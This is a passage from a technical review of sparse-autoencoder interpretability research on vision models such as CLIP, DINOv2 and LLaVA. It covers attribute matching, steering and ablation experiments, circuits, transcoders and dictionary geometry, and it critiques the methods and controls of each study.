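
People checked every pair kept in synCOCO. For synCUB, they checked only the pairs an image classifier had flagged. In a later blind check of 150 unflagged synCUB pairs, reviewers rejected 10.7%, so about a tenth of the unflagged edits may be faulty.

The score for these pairs, called TAPAScore, uses the coalitions already matched to the labels:

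$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}} .$$

Each Δ is an average over all pairs. A pair contributes 1 if the coalition switches on after the edit, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if it does not change. Δ_add is for the added attribute's coalition and Δ_rem is for the removed attribute's. If the striped-belly coalition switches on and the solid-belly coalition switches off, the pair adds 1 − (−1) = 2 to the score before averaging. If the solid-belly coalition stays on instead, the pair adds 1. The synCOCO edits only remove objects, so the highest possible score on that dataset is 1, and scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

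Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero, as they should, because switches in random directions cancel out. For the same reason, a good TAPAScore does not show that an edit affected only the intended coalition. Klotz and colleagues measured this separately and found that coalitions for attributes the editor was not supposed to change switched in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They call this drift low, but CUB has more than 300 such attributes for each edit, so 21% would be about 65 coalitions. Some of these switches may be correct, since adding stripes to a bird's belly can also change how its breast looks, and others may come from faults in the edited image.

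These experiments change the picture and leave the model alone, so they cannot show whether later layers use an atom.

### The effect of dictionary size

Coalitions of atoms matched the labels better than single atoms for all four types of SAE, on both datasets and for both models. Part of this advantage is automatic when the search selects by F1, because it starts with the best single atom and adds others only if they help, so the uncorrected score cannot be lower. To correct for this, the score of an untrained SAE, with atoms combined in the same way, was subtracted, and coalitions still matched better. The advantage was larger for DINOv2 than for CLIP on CUB, where single DINOv2 atoms matched poorly at every dictionary size.

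The best size for matching the CUB labels depended on the SAE type but was the same for both models. The response to edits often followed a different pattern.

| SAE type | Atoms at best label match | Response to edits, CLIP | Response to edits, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 512 | Follows the label match | Fairly stable at all sizes |
| Matryoshka | 256 | Follows the label match | Best at the largest sizes |
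| TopK | 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Peaks at 256 to 512, then falls less |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | Fairly stable | Peaks at 256 to 512, then falls moderately |

On COCO with CLIP, the label match levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 atoms. Beyond that size, the response to edits declined for every dictionary type except Matryoshka, which improved up to 2,048 atoms but scored lower than the others overall. The decline was mild with DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes as the best compromise, which is reasonable for their setting, although the DINOv2 results for Matryoshka are an exception.

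Across all the SAEs, a better label match correlated with a better response to edits on synCUB. On synCOCO, the correlation was near zero for coalitions and negative for single atoms, so label match alone does not reliably predict which dictionary will respond correctly.

Large TopK dictionaries may match the CUB labels well but respond badly to edits because some of their atoms detect species rather than attributes. CUB has 200 species, and birds of one species share most attributes. If nearly all the birds with a certain breast pattern belong to three species, three atoms that each detect one of those species would together match the label almost perfectly. Painting the pattern onto a bird of another species would not activate these atoms, because the bird would still look like its own species. Larger dictionaries have more room for species atoms. Comparing the matched atoms with the species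 labels would test this explanation.

The labels may also help explain why moderate sizes matched best. An average CUB attribute is present in about 10% of photos. With 32 active atoms per photo, the average atom is active on 12.5% of photos in a dictionary of 256, but on only 0.8% in a dictionary of 4,096. Three atoms from the larger dictionary could cover less than a quarter of an average attribute's photos, even if they were active only on photos with that attribute. This can't be the full explanation, because atoms differ widely in how often they are active and the TopK dictionaries matched best at 2,048 atoms. Still, 256 to 512 atoms is fewer than the number of dimensions in this CLIP model's embeddings, so the best size for recovering 312 attributes may not be the best size for describing the model.

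### The gap to a linear probe

A low match could mean that the model doesn't represent the attribute. To rule this out, Klotz and colleagues trained a linear probe for each attribute on the original embeddings and scored its predictions the same way as the atoms. Every SAE scored well below the probes, so the embeddings held information about the attributes that neither single atoms nor coalitions of three recovered.

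Mencattini and colleagues measured a similar gap on ADE20K's labelled regions, and it widened as the codes became less sparse. When an ordinary TopK SAE went from eight active atoms per patch to 256, its reconstruction improved, with variance explained rising 30 points to 91.2%, but its normalised F1 fell ten points to 48.0%. For a ReLU SAE, normalised F1 fell from 51.5% to 27.8%. The normalised scores may also be somewhat inflated, because the atoms' F1 for each class covers only images that contain that class. This means a "wall" atom isn't penalised for being active in outdoor scenes with no walls.

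The probe is a demanding standard because it uses labels to choose a weight for every dimension and can use anything that correlates with the attribute, including a bird's species. An atom learned without labels could represent the attribute more faithfully and still score lower. However, the gap does show that not every labelled attribute a probe can detect has its own atom.

### Objects and body parts in DINOv3

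In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on DINOv3 patch tokens and compared the atoms with ADE20K's labelled regions. They measured average precision, which is high if the patches where an atom has its largest weights belong to the class, and counted a class as recovered if its best atom reached at least 0.3.

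| Method | Variance left unexplained | Mean average precision | Classes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 51% | 0.03 | 3% |
| PCA | 29% | 0.09 | 8% |
| Semi-NMF | 30% | 0.09 | 8% |
| ReLU SAE | 17% | 0.22 | 26% |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 21% | 0.39 | 58% |

The SAEs clearly did best, but they also had more candidates to match to attributes than PCA, which used 256 components. A baseline with 16,384 random atoms would have shown how much this mattered. A large number of candidates is not enough on its own, since k-means had 16,384 clusters and still recovered almost no attributes.

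Reconstruction quality again poorly predicted how many classes an SAE recovered. A Matryoshka SAE without TopK left 59% of the variance unexplained but recovered 40.5% of the classes, more than the ReLU SAE. An SAE for another vision model, Perception Encoder, left only 12% of the variance unexplained but recovered 9% of the classes.

Beattie and colleagues then trained SAEs on 56,300 photographs of fish and compared them with labels for ten body parts. Atoms reached an average precision of 0.3 or more for seven of the ten. Parts that covered more patches, such as the head, generally had better matches than rare ones, so the evidence is weakest for rare concepts, as it was with repeated training.

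### Bad atoms and missing labels

Most atoms in a large dictionary cannot be matched to an attribute. With 312 attributes and at most three atoms per attribute, no more than 936 of 4,096 atoms can belong to a coalition, which leaves at least 77% unmatched. On COCO, with 80 categories, at least 94% are unmatched. The matching score averages over attributes, so these atoms don't lower it, whether they are meaningless or represent concepts that nobody labelled. The score measures how many of the annotators' concepts the dictionary covers, not how many of its atoms are concepts. Li ran into the same shortage of labels when testing whether atoms with the same effect in two SAEs also have the same name. Object annotations provided names for too few atoms to give an answer.

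Where a match exists but is poor, the example images can help find the cause. Klotz and colleagues looked at the four images that most strongly activated the atoms matched to several concepts:

- For "orange upperparts", three of the four birds were orange underneath and so lacked the label. The atoms seem to represent orange plumage wherever it is.
- For "striped breast", one bird was clearly striped but labelled as if it were not.
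- For "purple underparts", none of the four birds had the attribute, which is very rare in CUB.
- For "sports ball", all four pictures were of tennis, and one showed no ball.

The first atoms could be good atoms for a concept missing from the list, while the second case is an error in the labels. The purple atoms are a wrong match, and the tennis atom seems to represent the setting instead of the object.

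Label errors distort F1 scores most for rare attributes. An atom that detects its attribute perfectly will still score below 1 if annotators miss 20% of true cases and wrongly mark 2% of the other photos. If the attribute is present in half of 1,000 photos, the atom's F1 is 0.88. If it is present in only 10, the annotators mark 8 correctly and about 20 wrongly, and the atom's F1 is 0.42.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes an atom whose top images share the annotated attributes "white throat" and "black eyes". A match based on top images, like a name based on them, still needs to be tested on the rest of the photos.

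According to the review of superposition, a dictionary can disagree with the expected list of features and still describe the model correctly. If DINOv2 has no separate direction for upperparts, an atom for orange plumage is right and the label is too specific. Annotators could settle the simpler question of whether the atom tracks orange plumage by labelling a new set of photos for "orange plumage anywhere". A high F1 on those photos would show that the label was missing, while a low F1 would count against the atom.

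## Changing atoms and watching the model

An atom could track orange plumage perfectly and still have no effect on the model's output, if later parts of the model don't use that information from the embedding. Suppose a bird classifier scores a species by the inner product of the embedding with (1, 0), and the atom for orange plumage points along (0, 1). For the embedding (2, 3) the score is 2, and changing the weight of the orange atom doesn't change it.

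An active atom can also lower an output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) distinguish a unit's activation from its contribution, which is roughly the activation times the rate at which the output changes with that activation. They point out that a highly active unit can have a negative contribution, meaning it lowers the score of the class the network picks. In ResNet-50, contributions were also sparser than activations in every layer they examined, so many active channels had little effect on a given decision.

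Testing whether later layers use an atom takes a change inside the model, not just an edited image.

### The intervention

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a procedure that works on any vision transformer:

1. Run the model up to a chosen layer and encode the embedding y as a code x.
2. Decode x to get the reconstruction ŷ, and keep the error e = y − ŷ.
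3. Change the weight of one atom from x_j to x′_j.
4. Decode the changed code and add e back.
5. Run the rest of the model and compare the output with the original one.

The new embedding is

$$y' = Dx'+b_d+e = y+(x'_j-x_j)\,d_j .$$

Everything except atom j cancels, so changing its weight from 3 to zero subtracts three times the atom from the embedding. The edit is therefore equally precise for good and bad dictionaries, and a researcher can make the same edit with any other vector, such as a random direction, as a control.

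Leaving out the reconstruction error e changes the output even if every weight stays the same. In *Beyond Interpretability*, replacing CLIP's embeddings with SAE reconstructions lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 56.6% to 36.3%. If researchers edit an atom and also leave out e, either could change the output. They should therefore compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited one, not with the original embedding.

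Adding the error e back also has a drawback, because e still contains some haze if the dictionary captures haze only partly. Other atoms may contain haze too. So if setting the haze atom's weight to zero doesn't change the model's output, that is only weak evidence that the model ignores the concept.

### Blue feathers and sand

Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 atoms on layer 11 of a CLIP vision transformer. In a photo of a blue jay, they selected the wing and found an atom for which the images that activated it most showed blue feathers. When they reduced the atom's weight, a classifier's prediction changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. The switch to this particular species is more convincing than an arbitrary error, since almost any large disturbance could make a classifier stop predicting "blue jay".

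For DINOv2, researchers trained a linear classifier to label each patch of a scene and then suppressed an atom for sand in every patch. The edited embeddings went through DINOv2's last layer before reaching the classifier. The classifier then labeled the sand patches "earth, ground" or "water", and its labels for the rest of the picture hardly changed.

Stevens and colleagues conclude that their atoms are functionally independent of one another. Their evidence consists of examples found by hand with an interactive tool, which show that such atoms exist but not how common they are. They also don't report the effect of subtracting a random vector of the same length. The unchanged patches are less informative than they look, because an atom that is inactive on a patch has no weight there to remove.

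### Pencils in a love poem

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, which introduced the monosemanticity score, also includes steering experiments on LLaVA, a model that passes CLIP's patch tokens to a language model. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE between CLIP and the language model and left the language model unchanged. They set one atom's weight to a fixed value α on every token, then decoded the result without adding back the SAE's reconstruction error.

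In one example, LLaVA received a blank white image and a request for a short love poem. As the weight of an atom for pencils increased, the poem took on attributes of pencils and finally was only about pencils. In another example, LLaVA described a photo of knives and strawberries on a cutting board while a knife atom had negative weights. It first described the knives as wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, but still described the board and the strawberries.

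In a larger test, Pach and colleagues set one atom to a weight of 100 and prompted LLaVA to describe an image in exactly one word. They then measured the CLIP similarity between that word and the atom's 16 top images.

| Input | Atoms tested | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| White image | 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet photos | 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 |

Random pairs of images and class names average 0.185 on this measure, and correct pairs average 0.283. Steering moved the answers from about 27% of the way between these two averages to 75–80%. This is good evidence that the atoms' top images predict their effects, at least at high weights. The first row covers too many atoms for a few lucky choices to explain the result.

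The results with negative weights are harder to interpret. The encoder of this kind of SAE never produces a negative weight, so removing the knife atom means setting its weight to zero. A negative weight instead adds the opposite of the atom to the embedding, which the SAE never does when it reconstructs one. The disappearance of the knives therefore shows that LLaVA responds to the opposite of the atom, but not that it needed the atom to recognize knives.

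### How many atoms steer CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many atoms have a specific effect. They turned CLIP's output into probabilities over 5,000 words, set one atom to the same weight on every patch, and computed

$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\big)^2 ,$$

where P_i(v) is the probability of word v for image i before steering and P̃_i(v) is the probability afterwards. If steering moves all the probability to one word that was previously unlikely, S is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten such words, S is about 0.1, which was the threshold for calling an atom steerable.

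Of 12,000 atoms sampled from an SAE on layer 11, 1,322 (11%) passed. About 100 of these moved all the probability to a single word. A "dragon" atom did this, while one labelled "apache" spread the probability over words related to helicopters. The score doesn't account for meaning, so an atom that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promoted two synonyms. Good atoms can also score poorly. One promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" without favoring any of them, perhaps because the vocabulary had no word for its concept.

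A similar share of CLIP's own neurons was steerable. The SAE's advantage came from its size. A quarter of its atoms reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of the neurons reached about 50. But a quarter of the neurons is only 192, so the atoms reached 11 times as many words with over 60 times as many units. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable, since a larger sample includes more units that reach the same words. Even so, the comparison supports the claim that a dictionary provides more ways to steer the model, but not that each atom is better for steering than a neuron.

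The steering strength also affects what the test measures. Joseph and colleagues used a weight of 150 because larger values made no further difference. This is probably because CLIP rescales its tokens before producing the output. Once the added vector is much longer than the token, the rescaled token points almost exactly along the atom, whatever the image shows. Layer 11, counting from 0, is also the last of the model's twelve layers, so very little computation follows it. With these settings, the test mostly measures which words lie closest to the atom in CLIP's output space.

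### Removing groups of atoms

Joseph and colleagues also removed atoms to correct biased classifications. CLIP classifies gender less accurately on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, because hair colour and gender are correlated. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the background causes errors. They selected atoms that were more active on, for example, blond faces than on others, and set them to zero. In a strict version they chose the selection threshold for the best overall and worst-group accuracy, and in a relaxed one they accepted accuracy losses of up to four points in other groups. The table gives the highest worst-group accuracy across all layers and SAEs.

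| Units removed | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 77.8% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Random atoms | 77.8% | 78.9% | 22.4% | 22.6% |
| Selected neurons | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Selected atoms | 81.1% | 86.7% | 24.6% | 36.6% |

The selected atoms did best in every column, but the strict gains are small. All the worst-group figures for CelebA are multiples of 1/180, so the group probably contains 180 photos, and the strict gain is six photos. The relaxed gains are too large to dismiss in this way. The random control is also weak, because most atoms are inactive on any given image and removing them does nothing. Random atoms that are active as often as the selected ones would be a fairer comparison.

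The same method worked against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture. Removing 495 of the 49,152 atoms raised accuracy on three sets of attacked images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos fell by 0.7 points. Because the 495 atoms were removed together, these results support a claim about the group but not about any single atom in it.

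In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used PatchSAE, which has 49,152 atoms and covers every token of a CLIP model. For each ImageNet class, they found the atoms that its training images activated most often, then kept only those or removed only those. Accuracy was 68.3% with the original embeddings, 64.8% with the full reconstruction and 0.1% (chance level) with every atom off. Removing a class's top atoms sharply reduced accuracy. Removing the same number of random atoms, or of the atoms most active across the whole dataset, had little effect until the number was large.

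The dataset-wide control is valuable because it removes atoms that are also active, which changes the embedding too. It shows that the effect depends on which active atoms are removed. The reverse experiment, in which accuracy rises as more of the class's top atoms are kept, is less convincing. The description suggests that the atoms for each test photo are chosen according to its true class. If so, the selection itself gives the model information about the correct class.

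Neither experiment shows what in the image an atom responds to. Lim and colleagues use an atom's patch weights as a mask to mark its concept. But Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that the patches where a CLIP atom is active often aren't the ones that cause its activity. An atom that seemed to stand for an open mouth also depended on eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better name. Inserting the patches their method had identified as causes into images controlled the atom better than inserting those with the highest weights.

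### What adaptation changes

Lim and colleagues used PatchSAE to study MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP to a new task by training a few extra input tokens while keeping the model's weights fixed. They compared which atoms each class activated most often before and after adaptation.

| Dataset | Top atoms kept | Lost | Gained | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
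| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

The counts are averages per class. On the flowers dataset, accuracy rose by 32 points while the top atoms barely changed, and most of the 11 datasets followed this pattern. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mainly connects existing concepts to the right classes, with EuroSAT as the main exception.

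This interpretation is plausible, but the method is biased towards it. MaPLe also adapts the text encoder, which produces the class vectors, so it can change how atoms relate to classes without changing the image embeddings. An SAE trained on the original CLIP also has no atoms for directions that appear only after adaptation, so those directions would end up in the reconstruction error. Lim and colleagues trained a second SAE on an adapted model and got consistent results when they removed atoms, but that model was adapted to ImageNet, not to an unusual domain such as satellite images.

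In the flower result, the same atoms led to wrong predictions before adaptation and correct ones afterwards. An atom's effect therefore depends on how the rest of the model uses it, so examining the atom and its top images isn't enough to determine that effect.

### Circuits

The experiments so far treat the model as a black box between the edited layer and the output. A circuit describes what happens in between, as a graph of atoms in successive layers. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, built such graphs for a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP. They trained a TopK SAE on every layer and estimated the importance of a connection from atom u to a later atom d as

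$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u_0),$$

where m is the score of the class minus the average score of all classes, and u_0 is the atom's median activation. The product estimates how much u affects the class score through d. They started with the most important atoms in the last layer and worked backwards, keeping in each layer the atoms with the strongest connections to those already chosen.

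To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its median and measured how much of the class score survived, on a scale from 0% for an empty circuit to 100% for the full model. These are averages over circuits of different sizes, for 1,500 ImageNet images:

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random atoms | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
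| Selected atoms | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

This test supports atoms more strongly than the steering results do, because it keeps atoms at the weights they have in real images and compares them with neurons selected in the same way. A second test was less informative, because removing random atoms from the full model already cut the class score by 78 to 90%, compared with over 99% for the selected atoms.

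Some circuits are easy to follow. For a photo of a Granny Smith apple, the ViT's main atoms responded to green in layers 0 to 5, to round shapes from layer 6, to round fruit by layer 8 and to Granny Smith apples from layer 9. The circuit for "freight car" included an atom for graffiti, a misleading feature. Kim and colleagues removed one misleading atom for each of seven classes and tested whether the model could tell images of the class from images with only the misleading feature. This raised the AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.854 to 0.904 and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.1 points. A method that analyses all the training images of a class reached an AUC of 0.917.

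The graphs simplify the model a lot, because Kim and colleagues average each atom over all tokens, which discards its position, and don't model attention explicitly. Each layer's reconstruction error can also be a node, and one of their example circuits contains such a node. A score of 94% therefore doesn't mean that named concepts account for 94% of the decision.

### Replacing parts of the model

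A transcoder goes further than an SAE. It learns to compute the output of a layer's small network, the MLP, from that network's input, using sparse codes, so it can take the MLP's place. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which the codes of all layers up to j contribute to the output of layer j:

$$\hat y_j=\sum_{i\le j} z_i\,W^{i\to j}.$$

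Here z_i is the sparse code computed at layer i, and W^{i→j} contains the vectors that layer i's atoms add at layer j. With 128 active atoms per token and layer, CLIP ViT-B/32 had the following accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| MLPs replaced | CLS token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Layers 7 to 11 | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Layers 3 to 11 | 80.8% | 75.4% |
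| All layers | 80.9% | 68.9% |

The CLS column is a lenient test because the original MLPs still process every patch token, and the CLS token can draw on those tokens through attention. Removing the CLS token's MLP outputs entirely would show how much they matter. The last column is a more demanding test because errors accumulate from layer to layer, but the replacement still retained most of the accuracy. With smaller patches and JumpReLU, accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 84.3% for the original model.

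Even the full replacement leaves attention in place, so it does not explain how information mixes between patches. Simpler transcoders that use only their own layer's code did about as well (70.1% with all MLPs replaced), so accuracy does not favour the cross-layer transcoders. Chatzoudis and colleagues also tested their ranking of how much each source layer contributes to the last layer. Dropping the most important source layer for each image lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four preserved accuracy. These results support the ranking, but the team did not test whether individual atoms in those layers stand for concepts.

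### Steerable directions and units of the model

Steering an atom can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use the atom as a unit, because the output is sensitive to a great many directions. In 768 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of 0.036 with the vector that reads out a class. Assuming a linear readout of length one, adding this direction at a weight of 150 would change the class score by about 5.4. An atom with a cosine of 0.5 and an ordinary weight of 10 contributes 5. Strong steering can therefore produce large effects along directions that have little effect at ordinary strengths.

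Where researchers have made comparisons, learned atoms don't always win. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs, for example, did about as well as fully trained ones at editing embeddings. *Beyond Interpretability* supplies a case where the atoms are nearly irrelevant. Its method multiplies the weights of all active atoms by the same factor and adds the resulting change to the embedding, which raised CLIP's accuracy by up to 4.1 points. But the sum of all active atoms is just the reconstruction minus the offset b_d, so the new embedding is

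$$y+\alpha(\hat y-b_d)\ \approx\ y+\alpha(y-b_d),$$

where α sets the strength. Since b_d is close to the average embedding, the method pushes each image away from the average. Anyone could do that without a dictionary.

A second, more selective version finds similar images, uses CLIP's own predictions to split them into those of the same class and the rest, and adds the difference between the two groups' average codes. Steering with plain CLIP embeddings serves as a comparison, and is close to steering with a probe direction because both depend on class labels.

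| Dataset (ViT-B/32) | No steering | Plain CLIP steering | Steering with atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | 77.2% | 77.1% |
| CUB | 51.8% | 47.9% | 52.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 56.6% | 74.1% | 72.1% |

Steering with atoms helped on bird images, made no difference on CIFAR-100 and did slightly worse on Tiny ImageNet. An improvement from steering is therefore poor evidence that the model uses those atoms in its computation.

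A better test is to remove an atom at the weight it has in a real image and compare the effect with that of removing random and probe directions of the same length. Even then, an atom that merges two concepts could pass on most images. Suppose a model stores "car" along (1, 0) and "road" along (0, 1), and the dictionary has one atom halfway between them. For an image with both, removing the atom eliminates both concepts, as it should if the atom stands for a street scene. For an image with only a car, removing it leaves (0.5, −0.5), which is half the original car component and a negative road component. Testing whether one atom corresponds to one unit therefore requires intervening on the less common images that contain only one of the two concepts.

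## The geometry of a 32,000-atom dictionary of DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull*, by Fel and colleagues, examines how a 32,000-atom dictionary for DINOv2-B is organised as a whole, which experiments on single atoms cannot show. Their version of the model turns each image into 261 tokens of length 768: 256 patch tokens, one CLS token and four register tokens. They clustered tokens from 1.4 million ImageNet images into 128,000 groups and made every atom a weighted average of the groups' centroids (the archetypal constraint). The BatchTopK encoder used eight atoms per token on average.

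### Which atoms a task draws on

DINOv2 does not name objects or estimate distances by itself. People add a linear head for that, with one weight vector w for each output. Replacing the embedding y with its reconstruction splits an output's score into one term per atom:

$$w^\top y\ \approx\ w^\top Dx=\sum_j x_j\,(w^\top d_j).$$

The importance of atom j for that output is the average of its term over all tokens, which is its average weight times w^⊤d_j. Suppose an atom for rabbit ears has an average weight of only 0.02, because rabbits are rare, but an inner product of 3 with the "rabbit" weight vector. Its importance is 0.06, while a grass atom with an average weight of 0.5 and an inner product of 0.1 has an importance of 0.05. Because the head is linear, setting an atom's weight to zero lowers the average score by exactly its importance. Several standard attribution methods, some based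 on gradients and some on deleting parts of the input, give the same value.

Importance measures what the head uses from the embedding. Researchers trained the head with labels after DINOv2 was trained, so high importance doesn't show that DINOv2's own layers use the atom.

Classification used the largest share of the dictionary, segmentation less and depth estimation the least. Fel and colleagues think this is probably because the classification head has more independent outputs. The 100 most important atoms for each task were also more similar to each other than random atoms were, which they interpret as a sign that each task uses its own low-dimensional subspace. But some of this similarity follows from how the atoms were selected, and the comparison with random atoms doesn't control for that. For example, two atoms that each have a cosine of 0.5 with the same weight vector, and otherwise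 point in random directions, have an average cosine of 0.25 with each other.

### "Elsewhere" atoms

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important atoms is active across most of the picture but not on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "elsewhere" atoms. They become inactive when the animal is removed from the picture, so they are not background detectors.

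To find out what drives these atoms, the researchers hid random parts of an image and recorded an atom's activation over 8,000 forward passes. They then scored each location by the atom's average activation over the masks that left it visible. The animal scored highest, even though the atom was active everywhere except on the animal.

The heatmap of such an atom can mislead people about the classifier as well as about the atom's name. Self-attention has carried information about the rabbit to the background tokens, and a head that averages over patches counts those tokens as much as the rabbit's own. An atom with weight 0.5 on 200 background patches adds 100 to the total, as much as one with weight 2 on 50 rabbit patches. Because the heatmap highlights grass and sky, the classifier can seem to have the fault of recognising rabbits by their surroundings, when it is using information about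 the rabbit itself. Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence helps when something partly hides the object.

They interpret these atoms as a learned negation, roughly "the object exists, but not here". Absorption is a simpler possible explanation. Every token might carry the information that the picture contains a rabbit, but on the rabbit itself, more specific atoms for ears or fur might already include it. Because each token has only eight active atoms, the general atom would then be inactive there. Comparing the atom's inner products with tokens on and off the rabbit, before the encoder selects the active atoms, would help decide between the two explanations. The masking test doesn't, because the atom would depend on the rabbit under either explanation.

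### Boundaries and depth cues

The 50 most important atoms for segmentation all follow outlines, such as the edges of an animal's ears, a tower or a sea urchin's spines. They also lie close together in the dictionary. This makes sense because segmentation depends on where one region ends, and it shows a drawback of methods such as Spatial-SAE, whose smooth atoms favour filled regions over outlines.

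For depth, Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways and recorded how the 100 most important atoms responded. The responses formed three clusters:

- Atoms sensitive to geometric warping and to a filter that keeps fine detail respond to perspective, such as converging lines.
- Atoms sensitive mainly to a local median blur respond to shadows and soft changes in lighting.
- Atoms sensitive to both median and ordinary blur respond to abrupt changes in texture or sharpness.

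These match depth cues known from research on human and animal vision, and DINOv2 learned them without depth labels. The last two clusters are less certain to be distinct than the first, because a median blur removes both shadows and fine texture. Many atoms also responded to more than one alteration.

### Atoms for one kind of token

Fel and colleagues then averaged each atom's weight at each of the 261 token positions and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution. An atom equally active at every position has an entropy of about 8 bits, one equally active on only the four registers has 2 bits, and one active only on the CLS token has 0 bits.

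Most atoms had high entropy. Only one was exclusive to the CLS token, where it was active in every image. Hundreds were exclusive to the registers. The images that activate these register atoms most strongly share properties of the whole picture, including motion blur, lighting, rippling reflections, lens distortion and artistic style. This agrees with the earlier finding that models without registers store global information in patch tokens with unusually large norms.

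The CLS token can share atoms with patch tokens, and the training loss gives the registers more weight because each image has four register tokens but only one CLS token. The contrast between one atom and hundreds therefore doesn't mean that the CLS token contains little information.

### How widely an atom gathers information

"Elsewhere" atoms show that an atom can depend on a different area of the image from the one where it is active. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) use "information scope" for the area an atom depends on, and propose measuring it with a Contextual Dependency Score. They cut two crops from an image, one patch apart diagonally, so that most patches appear in both with identical pixels but different surroundings. For each crop, they turn the atom's weights on the shared patches into a distribution, then compute how far weight has to move to change one distribution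 into the other. The score is this distance divided by the diagonal of the shared grid, averaged over the atom's top five images.

In CLIP ViT-B/16, the shared grid is 13 by 13 patches, with a diagonal of 18.4. If an atom is active on a single patch and its activity moves three patches away in the second crop, it scores 3/18.4 = 0.16. Ro and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.14 for this model and call atoms below it local and atoms above it global, so this atom would just count as global. Of 24,576 atoms, 7,247 were global. The global atoms had a combined activation of 83 on long tokens and 1.7 on ordinary tokens, while the local atoms had 10 on long tokens and 32 on ordinary ones.

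They also subtracted each group's contribution from the embeddings and trained new linear heads on what remained. They scored segmentation by the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Model | Atoms removed | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation overlap | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | None | 74.8% | 25.9% | 0.88 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Global | 75.5% | 26.0% | 0.86 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Local | 64.9% | 11.7% | 0.95 |
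| CLIP ViT-L/14-336px | None | 80.7% | 24.9% | 0.81 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336px | Global | 82.1% | 24.0% | 0.79 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336px | Local | 82.9% | 15.5% | 0.88 |

Local atoms matter for segmentation, but they account for most of the activity on ordinary tokens, so removing them removes far more of the embedding. Removing a random group of atoms with the same total contribution would show how much of the drop in segmentation performance comes from losing local information itself.

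The score is also a doubtful measure of scope. An "elsewhere" atom depends on an object that may be far away, but it would count as local because its heatmap barely changes when the crop moves by one patch. An atom that is equally active on every patch would also count as local. A high score indicates that an atom's position is unstable, which is typical of long tokens but is only one way an atom can depend on the whole image.

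Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, build the distinction into the method. They train one SAE on patch tokens and another on the embedding of the whole image, then learn a matrix C that predicts the global code from the pooled local codes:

$$x_{\text{global}}\approx \mathrm{ReLU}\big(C\,\bar x_{\text{local}}+b\big).$$

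C is sparse and has no negative entries, so each global atom is linked to a few local ones. A test on Part-ImageNet, which labels the parts of animals and objects, used the best-matching atom for each of 11 broad categories and for each part to check whether C linked the right parts to the right categories. With BatchTopK SAEs, the links had an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.71 for links based on how often the same atoms were active together. With TopK SAEs, the gap was smaller (0.75 against 0.70).

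Learning the links therefore works better than counting, but a link only means that a local atom helps predict a global one. In this dataset a bird's head and a dog's head are separate parts, so an atom that matches one of them also indicates the category. An "elsewhere" atom for rabbits would also predict a global rabbit atom, and C could include it among the rabbit's parts.

### Comparing the dictionary with the linear hypothesis

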